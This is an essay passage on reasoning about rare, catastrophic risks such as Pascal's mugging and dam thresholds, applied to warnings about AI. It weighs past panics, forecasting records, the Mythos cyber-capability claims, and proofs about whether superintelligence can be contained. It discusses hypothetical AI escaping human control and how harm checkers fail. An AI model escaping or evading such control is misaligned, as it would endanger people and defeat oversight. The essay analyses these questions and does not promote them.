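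One reply is that the stranger's threat becomes less believable as he claims more victims. Robin Hanson suggested that very few people can ever decide the fate of a huge number of others, so the chance that you are one of them shrinks as that number rises. If doubling the victims halves the probability, the stranger gains nothing by doubling them, but this doesn't show that you should refuse his original demand.

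It helps more to ask what difference paying would make. With no evidence either way, some other magician is about as likely to kill the same people if you pay as this one is if you don't. The two possibilities cancel out, so you can keep your five dollars. The engineer's warning isn't cancelled out in this way, because a crack is a reason to think that lowering the water would help, and there is no equally good reason to think it would hurt.

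Other philosophers would ignore every probability below some tiny cutoff. This works against the stranger, but it gives odd results when people divide a risk into pieces. A danger with a one in a million chance of striking on any given day has a nearly 0.4 percent chance of striking within ten years. Someone who applied the cutoff to each day separately might never take a precaution that was worthwhile over the decade.

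The mugging doesn't justify dismissing every argument that combines a low probability with a high loss, though it is sometimes used that way. A home has well under a 1 percent chance of a serious fire in a given year, and few people think it unreasonable to insure against one. The 1 percent threshold for the dam is about as ordinary. The stranger's demand is absurd because nothing supports either his probability or his number of victims.

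### The safe uncertainty fallacy

People also make the opposite mistake of treating ignorance as a reason for calm. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that society should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology. Alexander describes the fallacy as concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

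Alexander's counterexample is an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, which would hardly be reassuring. Someone might list 100 things the aliens could want, such as trade, research or converts, and conclude that there is only a 1 percent chance that they will kill us. But the items need not be equally likely, and adding more of them would make the danger look smaller. Alexander also recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence was no more reassuring than the lack of known side effects in Hahn's example of an untested drug.

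Alexander's own alternative is open to the objection he made to the list of alien motives, that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. He says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and illustrates this with a meaningless question, "are bloxors greeblic?" But if bloxors might be greeblic, gromic or grellic, and we know nothing about any of these, a third seems as reasonable as a half. A rule that gave every unfamiliar disaster an even chance would also make it easy to exploit people by inventing disasters. In practice Alexander uses base rates where he can find them, as when he doubts that an untested drug cures cancer because most things don't.

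Uncertainty alone doesn't support Cowen's conclusion. The conclusion could follow if precautions were very costly or unlikely to work, since either would raise the probability of disaster needed to justify them. Someone who knows only that the chance of disaster is between 1 and 30 percent may still know whether to take precautions if that threshold is 0.1 percent or 60 percent.

### Limits on the threshold rule

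The rule gives sensible answers only if p and L describe the same event. Suppose the dam has a 5 percent chance of failing, but only one failure in 50 would do the full 1,000 million in damage and the rest would do 20 million each. The average loss from a failure is then about 40 million. Lowering the water would save about 1 million on average, so it is not worth even the lower price of 5 million. Multiplying the 5 percent by the worst-case damage would overstate the saving 25 times. Campaigners can easily make this mistake by quoting the probability of any harm alongside the size of the worst harm.

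The cost of acting has to include any new dangers it creates, as the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme did. Lowering a reservoir quickly can make an earth dam slip. If lowering the water had a 1 percent chance of causing a full collapse, its expected cost would rise from 5 million to 15 million, and the threshold for acting would rise from 1 to 3 percent.

A town with a limited budget can't act on every warning that passes the test. If it has 50 million to spend and receives 100 such warnings, each costing 5 million to act on, it can act on only ten. It should choose the ten with the largest expected saving per dollar, and it may have to turn down warnings with a probability well above 1 percent.

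Averages can also mislead when a loss would be ruinous. The rule treats a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 million as no worse than a certain loss of 10 million, but the town might recover from losing 10 million and not from losing 1,000 million. Households buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though it costs more on average than it pays out. A town that could not survive a collapse therefore has reason to act on warnings whose probability is somewhat below its calculated threshold. How far below depends on how much importance the town places on avoiding ruin, which can't be determined by counting past false alarms.

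## What do the two arguments show about warnings over AI?

Alexander wrote his essay on Astral Codex Ten because people kept answering his worries about AI with stories about old panics. His most serious worry is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill most or all of humanity. This has never happened, so both sides have looked for similar cases in the past.

### The case for calling it another panic

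In a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen argued the sceptical view that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and that AI had now set off a full-blown one. He also conceded that many technologies have done harm, so a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. He objected that panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate, which makes the serious ones harder to confront. His argument is more careful than the coffee thread, but given his concession, history alone cannot support his conclusion that AI will not kill us. He supports that conclusion with a direct argument that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, because it is mathematics and code with no goals of its own.

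Others put more weight on the history. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 prediction that a pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Lewis counts this as a failure because, he says, Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. That is roughly the number of deaths countries reported, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The prediction is a poor example of a false alarm, since the pundit was right that a deadly pandemic was coming and not far off on the toll.

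Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls predictions of ruinous war. After the First World War a British prime minister, among others, declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Morgenthau has been wrong so far, although governments worked hard to prevent such a war. The earlier prediction is harder to dismiss, because the next war killed tens of millions of Europeans even though European civilisation survived.

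Palladium makes a subtler version of the argument. It grants that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. But it argues that these predictions have been so numerous, and have spread in such similar ways, that they probably have a common cause unrelated to how plausible each one is. If so, we can learn little about the danger of AI from the spread of alarm about it, and we can't conclude that the danger is small.

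### Railways and self-copying machines

The investor Sarah Guo told a conference in December 2024 that everything from trains to electricity had once been considered the end of the world. There is little evidence for this. Victorian doctors did speculate in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains injured the brain, and that passengers with hidden "railway madness" might suddenly turn violent. This was much like a panic, but people feared for other passengers, not for humanity. New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires in 1889 after a crowd saw a lineman, John Feeks, die among the wires, and their fear seems reasonable. Apart from the worry about coal, even Palladium finds no popular fear in either industrial revolution that technology would destroy civilisation.

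Few of the familiar false alarms were warnings that a technology would end civilisation. One such warning was about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied the question and agreed that the machine was safe. Specialists have reached no such agreement about AI, and we can see that difference before we know whether the warnings about AI are right.

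The fear of grey goo from self-copying molecular machines is a closer match because, as with AI, technically knowledgeable people were warning of extinction from something nobody had yet built. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer, raised the possibility in a 1986 book. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, named nanotechnology, robotics and genetic engineering as threats to human survival. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* lists grey goo first among its overblown fears. By 2004 Drexler wished he had never coined the term, and Britain's Royal Society had concluded that self-copying machines were too far off for regulators to worry about.

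Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, also called these machines impossible. He argued in 2001 that the "fingers" needed to place single atoms would be too fat and too sticky to work. Drexler replied that living cells already assemble molecules precisely, and the two never settled the matter.

A sceptic can fairly conclude from this episode that experts sometimes warn of extinction from technologies that fail to arrive. Anyone who ignored grey goo for that reason in 2000 has been right for 25 years, but only about how soon the machines would exist. This reason for doubt is weaker for AI, because companies already sell AI systems and are improving them quickly, but it still applies to the claim that somebody will soon build a system able to overpower humanity.

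### When the builders give the warning

Many of the people who warn about AI also build it. In 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that those building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in developing the technology, called that figure "not unreasonable".

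Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best, when the industry has much to gain from making its products seem awesome. Andreessen suggested in 2023 that builders who confess to creating something terrible may be claiming credit for its importance, and he advised people to watch what they do instead of what they say. Hinton and Coxon both gave up their jobs, which by that test is good evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

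Earlier warnings from builders have a mixed record. In June 1945 a committee of scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, led by James Franck, warned that using it would start a nuclear arms race, and one followed. In 1974 Paul Berg and other biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that joined genes from different species, because the experiments might create dangerous new microbes. Later research suggested that most of them were much safer than Berg's group had feared, and regulators relaxed the rules. With so few cases, all of them famous, we can conclude only that builders' warnings are sometimes right.

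The number of builders who agree also matters. Thousands of people work on AI, so a few would probably give alarming estimates even if the danger were small. A survey of specialists is better evidence than a handful of resignations, because the people running the survey choose whom to ask before they know the answers.

### Two earlier alarms over AI

Critics also say that people worried about AI have already warned about models that turned out to be harmless. In late 2024, one defender of the warnings searched for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed and asked for examples on social media, but nobody supplied one. The search was far from thorough, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic.

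The search did find proposals for strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although companies had already released larger ones without disaster. People can ask for a precaution without predicting a catastrophe, just as they wear seat belts without expecting to crash. But if someone repeatedly asks for strict rules at levels that prove harmless, we have some reason to doubt their judgment of where the danger begins. Hinton's forecast is harder to fault so far, because he said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and nobody can call that wrong until 2043.

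The alarm that critics mention most often concerns GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given. In February 2019 its developer, OpenAI, withheld the full version, and people remember the company as having called it too dangerous to release. The announcement warned of misleading news stories, impersonation, spam and abusive posts, not extinction. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The warning looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, though a tentative one, but it was true of programs of that kind, since people have used later ones for spam and propaganda.

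Anthropic gave a stronger warning in April 2026, when it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It said the model showed "a leap" in finding software flaws and in working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill.

The research group combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a step up over earlier models in the institute's own tests, at a time when such skills were already improving rapidly.

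The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

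Anthropic was therefore right about exploiting flaws, but its claim about finding them remains unsettled. Nobody can say for certain whether releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have done serious harm, because Anthropic didn't do it. Sceptics point out that OpenAI released a rival, GPT-5.5, without a catastrophe. That comparison resembles Quiggin's use of Italy to judge Y2K, but it is weaker because Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 well behind the version of Mythos that Anthropic had restricted. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered critics who had called him alarmist about the model. He put the chance that people had exaggerated its abilities at 50 percent.

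### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts on particular threats and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, who usually start from base rates. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests, and AI did better than either group expected.

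| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

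Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have done badly on all four questions, so these are not four separate mistakes. The same caution helped superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and there they turned out to be right. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change.

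A later panel run by the same institute shows how base rates can mislead when methods change. Panellists forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland notes that the problems had existed for about a century on average and that mathematicians had solved one. He also gave weight to a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be near, and put the chance at 40 percent by 2030. The typical panellist put it at about 20 percent.

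In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

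Mayland gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027, and he will probably be right. The question requires recognition from the institute that awards the prizes, which waits at least two years after publication. So a forecaster can score well on the official question even if AI solves the problem years earlier than expected.

Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with the same people's answers about nine months later. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely importance by 2040, the superforecasters' rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half the gap between the two groups.

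### Progress and danger are separate questions

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger, because the chance of a catastrophe depends both on how capable AI becomes and on what capable AI then does. The tournament has tested only forecasts of capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and a 2 percent chance if it is slow.

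Someone who accepts those two figures and thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance would have an overall estimate of 3.6 percent. If recent results persuaded them that the chance of rapid progress is 60 percent, their estimate would rise to 6.8 percent. With the same change of mind, a sceptic who thinks both of the experts' figures are a hundred times too high would go from 0.036 to 0.068 percent. Both estimates nearly double, but the first is still a hundred times the second.

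Bregman (2026) misses this distinction in *Yes, you should panic about AI*. Bregman contrasts people who dismissed AI as hype, and were repeatedly wrong, with people who warned about it, and were repeatedly right, and asks whom we should believe. The warners deserve credit if they foresaw the pace of progress, but people can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. The comparison also leaves out warners who made bad forecasts and sceptics who made good ones. In the 2022 tournament, which included both, the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts had almost no relation to how much long-term danger they saw.

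Superforecasters also take some AI risks seriously. They gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62 percent. The wide disagreement is about extreme outcomes. In an earlier project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

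### Proofs that AI cannot do it, and that nobody can make it safe

Andreessen's remark about the toaster is a claim of impossibility, but it is only a judgement. He assumes that something has to be alive before its goals can endanger anyone. A chess program isn't alive and presumably wants nothing, but it will still take its opponent's queen if that helps it win.

In "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can use any machine-learning method and has access to perfect examples of situations paired with what people might do in them. She must produce a program of limited length that behaves like a person noticeably more often than random choice would. They proved that no method can do this reliably in practical time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the situations. They assumed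 a somewhat stronger form of the unproved conjecture that P is not equal to NP, one that also covers methods that make random choices.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof also makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof concerns a learner that must handle any pattern of situations and responses, including patterns as unpredictable as a good cipher. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the ones that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that some patterns are easier than others for any given learning method.

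The Riemann proof weakens the theorem as a reason for calm, though it doesn't refute it, since a program can be superb at mathematics and still, as Understanding AI suggests, struggle to plan a wedding. Developers also train systems by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is a different task from imitating sampled human behaviour. And a system could be dangerous whether or not it behaves like a person. Mythos, for example, can break into software.

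People who worry about AI also have an impossibility proof. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. For any program, we could write a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. Assuming the original is harmless while it runs, the new program does harm only if the original stops. A program that could always detect harm could therefore tell us whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

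This proof is sound but, like Turing's, it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. It also applies to a checker that looks for accounting errors, and people still write reliable accounting software. Engineers could refuse to run any system they can't prove safe. In 2025 Gabriel Melo and colleagues proposed building AI from parts already proved safe and designing it so that it always stops.

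AI's new ability to write proofs does not change the theorem, but it may make that approach more practical. Computers checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Defining exactly what a safe system must never do is harder. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but nobody has written a definition of harm that a computer could check in every situation. If the definition is bad, a system could be correctly proved to meet it and still be dangerous.

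### How far resemblance can move an estimate

Warnings about AI resemble a panic, with alarming headlines, competing politicians and people who profit from the attention. The alarms Mazur studied were consistent with a likelihood ratio for heavy publicity between a half and two. If we use a half, which favours the sceptic, someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent would lower it to 11 percent, and someone who had put it at 0.12 percent would lower it to 0.06 percent.

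Resemblance to a panic would need to be about 200 times as common among false warnings as among true ones to bring the worried group's 20 percent down to the sceptics' 0.12 percent. No count of past alarms supports a ratio near that, and the early alarm over leaded petrol was a true warning that resembled a panic. The two groups will have to settle most of their disagreement by arguing about AI itself. Whether either figure justifies a given precaution depends on the precaution's benefits and drawbacks.

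Past cases could be more useful for judging announcements that a new model is dangerous. Companies make them fairly often, and outsiders can test many of the claims within months, as Epoch AI did with Mythos. Someone who recorded the exact wording of every such announcement, and whether it proved correct, would in time have a useful base rate for judging the next one. That base rate would be much more informative for warnings about spam and software flaws than for warnings about extinction.
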